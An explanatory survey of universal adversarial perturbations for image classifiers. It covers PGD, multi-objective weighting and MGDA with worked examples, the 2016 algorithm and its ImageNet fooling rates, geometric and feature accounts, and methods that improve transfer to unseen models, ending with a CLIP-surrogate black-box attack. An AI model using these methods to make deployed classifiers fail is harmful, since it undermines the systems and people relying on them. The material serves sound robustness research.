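# Universal adversarial perturbations and triggers, and the conflicts between attack objectives

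## Adversarial inputs, universal perturbations and attacks with several objectives

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that makes a machine-learning model fail on most of the inputs an attacker adds it to. For an image classifier, which assigns each image a label from a fixed list, the change is usually a faint pattern of pixel values. For a language model, the equivalent is a trigger, a fixed string of tokens (the fragments of text the model reads) that the attacker adds to many different prompts. A trigger at the end of a prompt is called a suffix.

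*Universal adversarial perturbations*, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), showed that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. Others soon found them in other tasks, and a survey by Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, lists image segmentation, depth estimation, image retrieval, text classification and speech recognition. These patterns are of interest partly because they save an attacker computation. An attacker who needs a separate change for each input has to solve a new optimisation problem every time, usually with access to the model. A universal perturbation takes one long computation, after which the attacker only has to add it to each input.

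The best small change for one input is rarely the best for another, so finding a universal perturbation is already an optimisation problem with several objectives. An attacker may add more, such as fooling several models at once, escaping a detector or looking natural. These objectives can compete for the same limited amount of change.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on their size

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks that use these inputs as deployment-stage attacks, which happen after training and alter only the model's input. Its definition also requires the altered input to stay similar to the original, for instance by keeping the distance between them small under some metric.

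That measure is usually a norm, which gives a vector a length. An image with $d$ pixel values is a vector $x$ in $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the attacker adds a change $r$, also a vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$. The $\ell_2$ norm of $r$ is its Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the bound $\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. For example, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which is eight steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An $\ell_2$ bound permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change. Either bound only approximates what a person would notice, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) left better measures of visual similarity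 to future work.

To find an adversarial example, the attacker uses the loss $L(h(x), y)$, a number that grows as the output of the model $h$ fits the label $y$ less well. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the simplest attack takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ along the sign of each of its components. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

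$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(h(x^t), y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns the nearest point within the bound. Each round has two parts: step uphill, then project back. For an $\ell_\infty$ bound the projection simply clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of its original. For an $\ell_2$ bound it shrinks the change to length $\varepsilon$ whenever the step has made it longer. Bui and colleagues run 100 steps of size $2/255$, so a pixel value that starts unchanged can reach the edge of its range after four steps; in the other 96, values can turn back as the gradient changes. (The word "descent" survives because raising a loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

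PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input within the bound, because the loss surface has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their evidence came from attacking individual images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of small images, so it does not show how well PGD performs when a single perturbation has to work on thousands of images.

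### The definition of universality

For the universal case, write $\mu$ for the distribution from which inputs come, $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to $x$, and $v$ for the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues impose two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi$$

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The perturbation's size in the chosen norm is at most $\xi$. It may fail on at most a share $\delta$ of inputs, so with $\delta = 0.1$ it must change the predicted label of at least nine inputs in ten. "Universal" therefore means "most inputs", with a threshold that the researcher sets. Researchers estimate the probability with the fooling rate, which is the share of inputs in a test set whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds $v$.

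The second condition compares the classifier's new label with its old one, not with the true label. If the model mistook a cat for a dog and the perturbation changes the answer to "cat", the image still counts as fooled. The fooling rate also does not capture which label replaces the old one. When an attacker wants a particular output, as in most attacks on language models, researchers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach a stated goal according to a stated test.

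Chaubey and colleagues describe the task geometrically. A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one or more for each label, separated by decision boundaries. For a single image, the shortest way out of its region is at right angles to the nearest boundary. A universal perturbation must move many images, each near a different part of the boundary, out of their regions with the same displacement. The usual explanation for why this works is that the directions of the boundaries near different images are correlated. If they were unrelated, a single displacement would have no realistic chance of working for so many images.

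The fooling rate itself is a poor target for gradient methods, since a label either changes or does not and a tiny step usually alters nothing. Attackers therefore raise a loss in its place. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, give the standard objective as the average loss over $n$ inputs:

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

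In this formula $y_i$ is the label that the model predicts for the unaltered input. PGD carries over with one alteration, the replacement of the gradient for one input by the mean of the gradients for all of them:

$$v^{t+1} = \Pi_\xi\Big(v^t + \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_v L\big(h(x_i+v^t),\, y_i\big)\Big)$$

The method is not specific to images. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies an update of this form to neural networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions. It also notes that collecting gradients from many samples at every step is computationally demanding. The common remedy is to use a small random batch of inputs at each step.

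### Two kinds of transfer, and what the attacker knows

Transfer across inputs is success on inputs that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues measure this by computing a perturbation from 10,000 training images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counting changed labels on 50,000 other images. Transfer across models is success on a model that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. Measuring it requires at least one other model, and usually several with different architectures.

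A perturbation can fool one network on new images yet fail on other networks, because it may exploit a weakness that the first network shows on nearly all photographs but the others don't share. The formal definition of universality covers only inputs, because $\mu$ is a distribution of inputs and the classifier $\hat{k}$ stays fixed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues nevertheless called their perturbations doubly universal because they transferred to both new images and other networks, though the fooling rates on other networks were lower.

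How much the second kind matters depends on the attacker's access. NIST distinguishes three levels:

- In a white-box attack the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. PGD in its plain form belongs here, since it needs the model's gradients.
- In a black-box attack the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send it queries and see the answers.
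- Gray-box attacks lie between, for example where the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

An attacker without access to the target's gradients can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model that they can inspect, then try it on the target. The attack succeeds only to the extent that the perturbation transfers between the models. According to NIST, white-box attacks are studied mainly to test a system against a worst-case adversary. A high white-box fooling rate does not predict what an outsider could achieve.

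### One objective per input

The average loss hides a choice. Bui and colleagues write the universal attack without it, as a list of functions that should all rise together:

$$\max_{\|v\| \le \xi}\ \big[f_1(v), \dots, f_m(v)\big], \qquad f_i(v) = L\big(h(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

Each input contributes one objective for each model, so twenty images on two models make forty objectives. An attack on one image also has several objectives if it must fool several models or still work after several transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness.

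When an attack has several objectives, one perturbation dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A perturbation is Pareto-optimal if no allowed perturbation dominates it, which means no objective can improve without another getting worse. Suppose three perturbations produce the losses (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) on two images. The first two dominate the third, but neither dominates the other. Choosing between such solutions requires deciding how much each objective matters, as Sener and Koltun (2018) point out in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* for the related problem of training one network on several tasks. Pareto-optimality is also a weak guarantee for an attacker, because a perturbation that uses the whole allowed change to raise the loss on one image can be Pareto-optimal and still leave every other image correctly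 labelled.

Three methods of turning the list into a single step recur in this field. The oldest is the weighted sum, with fixed weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i f_i(v)$$

A weighted sum with equal weights is equivalent to the average. Sener and Koltun object that a weighted sum makes sense only when the objectives do not compete, and that finding good weights takes a lot of computation. The first objection is too strong, because averaging the gradients is the correct way to improve the average loss if that is the goal, as Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. But a universal attack aims to fool as many images as possible, and the average loss can rise without any increase in that number if the model becomes more confident in its wrong predictions on a few images that are already fooled.

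Min-max weighting gives most weight to the objective that is currently doing worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, write it for losses that should fall. With the signs reversed, for losses that should rise, it reads:

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\xi}\ \min_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i f_i(v) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w - \tfrac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\Big\|_2^2$$

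The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains all lists of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Without the last term, the inner minimum puts all the weight on the lowest loss. The method then jumps from one input to another, which Wang and colleagues found unstable. The last term penalises unequal weights, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. The formula counts only the worst objective when $\gamma$ is near zero and becomes the plain average when $\gamma$ is very large. Their algorithm alternates one projected gradient step on the perturbation with one on the weights. A large final weight indicates an input that is hard to fool.

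Min-max weighting leaves the model unchanged, but its name makes it easy to confuse with adversarial training, a defence that also solves a min-max problem. In adversarial training, the defender adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on inputs that an attack has made as harmful as possible.

The third method, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), uses the gradients where min-max weighting uses the losses. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, constructed it to find a direction that improves all criteria at once. At each step it solves

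$$w^* = \arg\min_{w\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \nabla f_i(v)\Big\|_2^2$$

and moves along the combined gradient $g = \sum_i w_i^* \nabla f_i(v)$. The vector $g$ is the shortest one that any weighted average of the gradients can produce. Its inner product with every single gradient is at least $\|g\|^2$, so if $g$ is not zero, a small enough step along it raises every loss. An equivalent description, which *Multiple Wasserstein Gradient Descent Algorithm for Multi-Objective Distributional Optimization* (2025) gives, is that MGDA looks for the direction in which the smallest of the improvements is as large as possible.

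### Two gradients, worked through

Suppose an attacker wants a single perturbation with two components to raise the losses on two inputs. At the current perturbation, the gradients of the two losses are $a = (2, 0)$ and $b = (-1, 1)$. Their inner product is $2\cdot(-1) + 0\cdot 1 = -2$, so a small step along either gradient lowers the other loss.

The plain average of the gradients is $(0.5, 0.5)$. Its inner product with $a$ is 1 and with $b$ is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so a small step in this direction raises the first loss and leaves the second unchanged to first order.

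For MGDA with two objectives, Sener and Koltun give the weight on the first gradient in closed form:

$$w_1 = \frac{(b-a)\cdot b}{\|a-b\|^2} = \frac{(-3,1)\cdot(-1,1)}{10} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

(If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, one clips it to that range.) The other weight is 0.6, and the step is $0.4\,(2,0) + 0.6\,(-1,1) = (0.2, 0.6)$. Its inner product with $a$ is 0.4, and with $b$ it is $-0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, so both losses rise at the same rate.

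Min-max weighting also depends on which loss is currently lower. If the second loss is lower and $\gamma$ is close to zero, all the weight goes to $b$, and the first loss falls as fast as the second rises.

| Step | Direction | Rate of change, first loss | Rate of change, second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| All weight on the second loss | (−1, 1) | −2 | 2 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
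| MGDA, signs only | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| MGDA, second component already at its upper limit | (0.2, 0) | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The last two rows show that MGDA's guarantee of improving every objective holds for the raw step but may not hold after the sign and projection operations used in attacks. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, Bui and colleagues step along the sign of the combined gradient and then project back into the bound. In this example the signs of $(0.2, 0.6)$ are $(1, 1)$, the same direction as the plain average, so the gain for the second loss disappears. If the second component of the perturbation is already at its upper limit, projection removes that component of an ordinary MGDA step, and the second loss falls.

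Two problems can spoil a joint step. Gradient conflict means that two gradients have a negative inner product, as $a$ and $b$ do, being 135 degrees apart. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict does little harm by itself but becomes damaging when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss surface curves sharply. Gradient dominance means that one objective governs the joint step because its gradient is much larger, whatever the angle between the two. Yu and colleagues measure similarity in size by $2\|a\|\|b\|/(\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2)$, which is 1 when the lengths are equal and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. For $a$ and $b$ it is 0.94, so they conflict with hardly any dominance.

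The method determines which objective dominates. If the gradients are instead $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.2)$, they are at right angles and so do not conflict. Their average, $(1, 0.1)$, raises the first loss a hundred times as fast as the second. MGDA puts 99 per cent of the weight on the shorter gradient, because it chooses the weights that make the combination as short as possible. Both losses then rise at a rate of about 0.04, whereas the average raises the first at a rate of 2. Bui and colleagues measured the same weighting towards the smallest gradient in an attack on four classifiers.

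MGDA stops at a Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero, for instance because two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Every Pareto-optimal point inside the bound is Pareto-stationary. But *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that when the losses are not convex, as is usual with neural networks, a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal, just as a flat spot on an ordinary loss surface may not be its lowest point. Even when MGDA reaches a Pareto-optimal point, it gives no control over which one. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) makes this criticism and adds that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods because it protects the objective with the smallest gain at every step.

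MGDA has another drawback for an attacker, because it is meant to raise the loss on every input, including inputs whose labels have already changed. Bui and colleagues describe this as useless effort. If the perturbation's size is limited, the result can be perturbation waste, where the attack uses part of the allowed change on a goal already met while another is still unmet.

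## The first universal perturbations for image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the first universal perturbations with an algorithm that went through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm added the smallest correction that worked for that image. It skipped images on which the perturbation already worked, which avoided one obvious kind of waste. The algorithm used neither an average loss nor weights on the images.

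### The 2016 algorithm

The attacker starts with $v = 0$ and a set $X$ of $m$ images. For each image $x_i$ in turn, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It compares $\hat{k}(x_i+v)$ with $\hat{k}(x_i)$. If the labels differ, it moves on to the next image.
2. If they agree, it looks for the shortest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that takes the perturbed image across a decision boundary.
3. It adds $\Delta v_i$ to $v$ and projects the sum back into the bound.

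In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \hat{k}(x_i+v+r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_\xi(v + \Delta v_i)$$

After each pass through $X$, the algorithm computes the fooling rate on $X$ and starts another pass unless the rate has reached the target $1-\delta$. The search for $\Delta v_i$ is an attack on a single image, and no efficient way is known to solve it exactly for a deep network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, their earlier method for approximating the shortest path to the decision boundary.

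Each correction is computed for only one image, so it can undo the effect on another. Suppose the perturbation $v$ has two components. Image A changes label once $v\cdot(1,0)$ reaches 1, and image B once $v\cdot(-0.6,\,0.8)$ reaches 1. The algorithm first moves to $(1,0)$, which fools A. The correction for B then moves it to $(0.04,\,1.28)$, where A returns to its original label. Further passes approach $(1,2)$, where both images sit on their boundaries. Fooling either image alone requires a perturbation of length 1, but fooling both requires a length of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. If the length is limited to 2, no perturbation fools both images, and the algorithm alternates between them without reaching a fooling rate of 100 per cent.

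The algorithm looks for any perturbation that reaches the target within the bound, not the smallest or most effective one. The order of the images in $X$ affects which perturbation it finds. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled $X$ five times for the network GoogLeNet, they got five different perturbations. The normalised inner product of any two (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) was at most 0.1.

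### Fooling rates on new images and other networks

For the main experiment, they used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten from each of the 1,000 classes, to compute a separate perturbation for each of six networks. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the scale of 0 to 255. They then added each perturbation to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, none of which the algorithm had used, and tested it on its own network and the other five.

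| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate, images used | Fooling rate, new images | Fooling rate on the other five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |

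The perturbations fooled the networks almost as often on new images as on the images used to compute them. The largest drop was 1.9 percentage points, for GoogLeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the number of images used to compute the perturbation for GoogLeNet. With only 500 images, one for every two classes, the perturbation still fooled the network on more than 30 per cent of the validation set, compared with 78.9 per cent with 10,000 images.

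Transfer across models was weaker and uneven. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than 53 per cent of images, while the one computed for GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16 on only 39.2 per cent, the lowest rate for any pair. Rates were highest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. Transfer also depended on direction. The VGG-19 perturbation fooled GoogLeNet on 53.6 per cent of images, but the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled VGG-19 on 39.8 per cent.

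A low fooling rate does not show that a network is robust in general. VGG-16 was the second hardest of the six networks to fool under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, but it was the easiest, at 90.3 per cent, in a parallel experiment that limited the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm to 2,000, about a twenty-fifth of the norm of an average image. The rates apply only to these six networks, which all date from 2016 or earlier. Later attacks fool some of them more often under the same limit on pixel changes.

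### Shared geometry of decision boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to correlated decision boundaries, and part of their evidence is how small the perturbations are. According to earlier theory, a random vector changes an image's label only when its length is around $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance from the image to the nearest boundary, a product of about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. If boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would have to be about that long. But a perturbation of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 85 per cent of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on 10 per cent.

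The same figures can be used to estimate how much longer a perturbation must be to work on many images instead of one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$ values, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388 and the nearest boundary is about 50 units away. On this rough estimate, a universal perturbation is forty times as long as the shortest change for a typical image, and a tenth as long as a random vector long enough to have the same effect.

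They then examined the boundaries directly, again on CaffeNet. For each image they computed the shortest change $r(x)$ that reaches the boundary, which is at right angles to it. They scaled these vectors to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\ \cdots\ \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right]$$

The singular vectors of $N$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the columns lies along each, and the singular values measure that amount. For a binary linear classifier, all the columns lie along one line, so only one singular value is nonzero. The singular values fall slowly when the columns are drawn at random, but CaffeNet's fell quickly, so a small share of the directions spans a subspace that contains most of the boundary normals.

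To test whether this subspace matters for attacks, they drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images not used to compute $N$. It fooled the classifier on nearly 38 per cent of them, almost four times the rate for an unrestricted random vector of the same length. This is good evidence that the images share vulnerable directions. The algorithm raises the rate to 85 per cent by choosing a particular direction instead of drawing one at random.

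The geometric account is less helpful for explaining which labels the fooled images receive. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from one label to another whenever the perturbation moved most images of the first class to the second. The graph had separate parts, and in each part nearly all the arrows pointed to a single dominant label, which nobody had chosen in advance. Boundaries with similar orientations could just as well lead to hundreds of different labels, so explaining the dominant labels requires an additional assumption. The researchers hypothesized that these labels occupy large regions of image space, but did not test this.

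### The perturbation as a feature

Dominant labels may arise because the network treats the perturbation as evidence for a class, as it would treat a beak or a wheel in a photograph. Li, Yang and colleagues argue for this view in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*. They ran VGG-16 on a perturbation alone and on the perturbed image, then compared the two lists of class scores. The lists were strongly correlated for a universal perturbation but not for one made for a single image, so the universal pattern largely determines the output. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that the original image behaves somewhat like random noise when a universal perturbation is added to it.

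Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) ran the most detailed experiments, reported in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They compared universal perturbations with perturbations made for single images, using projected gradient descent for both so that universality was the only difference. Each perturbation was targeted, meaning it was designed to make the classifier predict one chosen label. The main classifier was a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on ten broad ImageNet classes such as bird, car and feline.

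When they magnified the universal perturbations, they could make out shapes from the target class, such as bird heads and the outlines of cars, whereas perturbations for single images looked like noise. To test whether these shapes were what affected the network, they cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each patch alone. The patches with the highest attack success rates also looked most like the target class. For $\ell_2$ perturbations, they first scaled every patch to the same length, so the strongest patches could not have succeeded simply by being larger changes.

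The less recognisable regions also had some effect. Under an $\ell_\infty$ bound, the attack succeeded less often when Park and colleagues blanked out the weakest patches, and also when they replaced those patches with copies of the strongest. The parts of a perturbation evidently interact, so its effect does not come from the bird-head patterns alone.

They also shifted the perturbations across the image. When they moved a perturbation made for one image by more than eight pixels, its success rate fell to 10 per cent, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect at much larger shifts. This result is weaker support for the feature account than it may seem, because universality nearly implies tolerance to shifts. A universal perturbation has to work on shifted photographs as well as the originals, and if the network's output is largely independent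 of position, shifting the photograph one way is equivalent to shifting the perturbation the other way. Park and colleagues make this argument themselves.

If universal perturbations contain features of a class, a network might be able to learn the class from them. To find out, Park and colleagues built a training set in which every image carried a perturbation towards a randomly chosen class and had that class as its label. A photograph of a dog with a perturbation towards "bird" counted as a bird. Only the perturbations could teach a new network anything about the labels. They then tested the network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs:

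| Test setting | Perturbation made for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes, $\ell_2$ bound | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, $\ell_\infty$ bound | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ bound | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The accuracies for universal perturbations are above the 10 per cent expected by chance, so a network can learn something from them, but it learned far more from the noise-like perturbations. A pattern that a person can recognise as a bird therefore contains less of what networks use to identify birds in general.

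When images share a perturbation, competition between them changes its content as well as diluting it. Park and colleagues tested this with pairs of images. Training on perturbations of length 6, each shared by two images, gave 57.1 per cent accuracy. If sharing only halved each image's allowance, training on perturbations of length 3 for single images should have given about the same accuracy, but it gave 76.6 per cent. In a separate measurement, the attack success rate also falls as more images share one perturbation.

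### Where the two explanations meet and differ

The geometric and feature accounts are compatible. If a network responds strongly to a faint bird head wherever it appears, adding one will push many different images in a similar direction, and the normals to the decision boundaries near those images will line up. On this reading, the low-dimensional subspace results from the features the network has learned. The singular-vector experiment is consistent with this, although it does not show that any of the 100 directions corresponds to a recognisable feature. The feature account better explains the dominant labels and the recognisable patches, because the angles of the boundaries alone predict neither.

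Supporters of the feature account disagree about what kind of feature universal perturbations are. Li and colleagues call them robust features, because they dominate the output and withstand interference from perturbations made for single images. Park and colleagues call them non-robust. In their usage, a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if an attacker limited to small changes cannot destroy that correlation.

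This dispute is partly about words, but one experiment bears on the substance. Park and colleagues took a universal perturbation computed on an ordinary network and added it at increasing strength to images given to an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network did not respond at any strength they tried. It did respond to universal perturbations computed on itself, so it was not insensitive to added patterns in general. This favours their classification, since a network trained to rely on robust features should have responded to an amplified robust feature.

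The feature account also gives reason to doubt that the 2016 perturbations were diverse. Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for the same target produced much the same shapes in different places. A pattern and a shifted copy of it can have an inner product near zero, so a small inner product between the pixel values of two perturbations is weak evidence that they exploit different weaknesses.

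### Attempts to improve transfer across models

Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred less well than perturbations made for single images, to a VGG-16 and to a second ResNet-18 that differed from the source network only in its random initialization. They counted only images on which the perturbation had already fooled the source network, so the difference is not explained by universal perturbations fooling that network less often. Researchers have since tried to improve transfer by relaxing the definition of universality, varying the surrogate model during the attack, and replacing the surrogate with a more general model.

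Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, start from an argument that a fixed perturbation should transfer badly. Suppose that whenever a set of classifiers contains $f(x)$, it also contains the shifted version $f(x+b)$ for every vector $b$. Then for any perturbation $v$ the attacker picks, the set contains a classifier that first subtracts $v$ from its input. All perturbations are therefore equally ineffective against the best classifier in the set.

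The proof is sound, but it applies less widely than they suggest. They describe the assumption as mild and say it fits multi-layer networks. It holds if the first layer is fully connected, because its bias terms can absorb the shift. A convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position, so it cannot cancel a pattern that varies across the image. The networks in their experiments begin with convolutions. The result also concerns a classifier designed with the perturbation already known, and nothing in the training of an independent network would teach it to subtract that perturbation.

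Their remedy is to fix only a direction $\delta$ and choose a multiplier $\tau_i$ for each image, with $|\tau_i| \le \varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{|\tau_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\tau_i\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

This removes some conflicts between images. If half the images have gradient $g$ and the other half $-g$, the mean gradient is zero and no single perturbation raises the loss on both groups to first order. If the attacker can choose the sign for each image, the direction $g$ raises every loss. For small changes, the best direction is approximately the top principal component of the gradients (the direction along which they have the most total squared length), whereas the best fixed perturbation follows their mean. However, the attacker has to do some computation for each new image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already used a similar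 method, a fixed direction with varying size, when they fine-tuned a network against its own universal perturbations.

On ImageNet, universal directions transferred better between networks than ordinary universal perturbations did. Choi and Farnia's accuracy-based measure of transfer averaged about 63 per cent for the directions and 42 per cent for the ordinary perturbations over all 30 pairs of different networks they tested. When every image received the same multiplier, the directions' fooling rates on the networks they came from were still between 87.2 and 93.6 per cent, so letting the multiplier vary between images was not the main reason for their strength on those networks.

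The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline seems poorly optimised. Choi and Farnia's ordinary universal perturbations fooled their own source networks on only 56.3 to 79.8 per cent of images. Zhang and colleagues reached 86.1 to 96.3 per cent with a mean-gradient attack of the same basic kind, though the networks and bounds differed.

Ordinary perturbations from different networks were also nearly orthogonal, with cosines (normalised inner products) of at most 0.01 in absolute value, yet they transferred substantially. This is another sign that inner products between pixels are a poor guide to what perturbations have in common.

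Dynamic maximin optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the perturbation fixed and varies the surrogate. It extends the method of Li and colleagues, who first alter each training image slightly so that the network gives its label more confidently, and then look for a universal perturbation that fools the network even so. Zhang and colleagues adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ in the same way:

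$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le\xi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+v),\, y_i\big)$$

$$(\theta_i^*, x_i^*) = \arg\min_{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho,\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}\ L\big(h_{\theta'}(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

The radii $\rho$ and $r$ limit how far the parameters and the image may move. For each batch of 125 images, the method takes ten steps on a copy of the parameters, ten on the images and then one on the perturbation. It enlarges both radii over 20 passes. Because the network is slightly different for every batch, the perturbation cannot depend on the exact parameters of any one network.

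This did little for white-box attacks, which had little room to improve. The average fooling rate across five networks was 95.9 per cent, compared with 95.0 for the best earlier method and 82.5 for the 2016 algorithm. Transfer to other networks improved more, as the table below shows. The table averages the rates published by Zhang and colleagues over the 20 pairs of different networks. Their own averages also include the network used to compute the perturbation.

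| Method | 10,000 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm, as Zhang and colleagues reran it | 39.8% | 19.8% |
| Mean gradient on small batches | 56.1% | 32.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| Gradients combined from several small batches (2023) | 61.2% | 47.8% |
| Dynamic maximin optimisation | 64.3% | 59.4% |

Dynamic maximin optimisation beat the best earlier method by 3.1 points with 10,000 images and by 10.7 points with 500. It therefore helps most when an attacker has few images. On VGG-16, it took 2 hours 21 minutes to compute a perturbation, about five times as long as the mean-gradient method.

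The table exaggerates progress since 2016, because the rerun of the old algorithm scored well below the original. The rerun fooled GoogLeNet on 55.0 per cent of images, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported 78.9 per cent. Their cross-network fooling rates average about 51 per cent on nearly the same five networks (they used CaffeNet, a close relative of the AlexNet in the later experiments), so nine years of work raised average transfer by about 13 points. Some pairs did not improve. For example, VGG-16's perturbation fooled ResNet-152 on 63.4 per cent of images in 2016 and on 50.0 per cent with the 2025 method. Different copies of the networks may account for part of this.

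Perturbations transfer even less well from transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, to convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues used four transformers as surrogates and obtained averages between 39.5 and 54.6 per cent, higher than those of the three other methods they tried.

### One public model as the surrogate

In all these experiments, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same dataset. An outside attacker may not have that dataset or a model trained on it. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, replaced the matched surrogate with CLIP, a public model that maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space, with images close to captions that fit them. Their attack, UnivIntruder, requires the list of the target's class names but no access to the target. For ImageNet classifiers, they computed the perturbation on images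 from a larger collection, excluding every class the targets had been trained to recognise.

The perturbation has to produce a chosen label. UnivIntruder measures how adding the perturbation moves an image's vector, and compares this movement with the direction from a caption for the image's original class to a caption for the chosen class. The loss rewards movement towards the chosen class and penalises movement towards the names of the other classes. Using the movement instead of the final position removes quirks of the training images, such as a colour tint, because these are present both before and after the perturbation is added. While computing the perturbation, UnivIntruder also randomly rotates, rescales, shifts, flips and partly covers the images, so that the result does not depend on the details of CLIP's processing.

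The random alterations mattered most. When Xu and colleagues removed them, the attack's success rate against ResNet models on ImageNet fell from 77.6 to 2.4 per cent. Removing the other class names instead lowered it to 20.4 per cent, and using positions in place of movements lowered it to 66.8 per cent.

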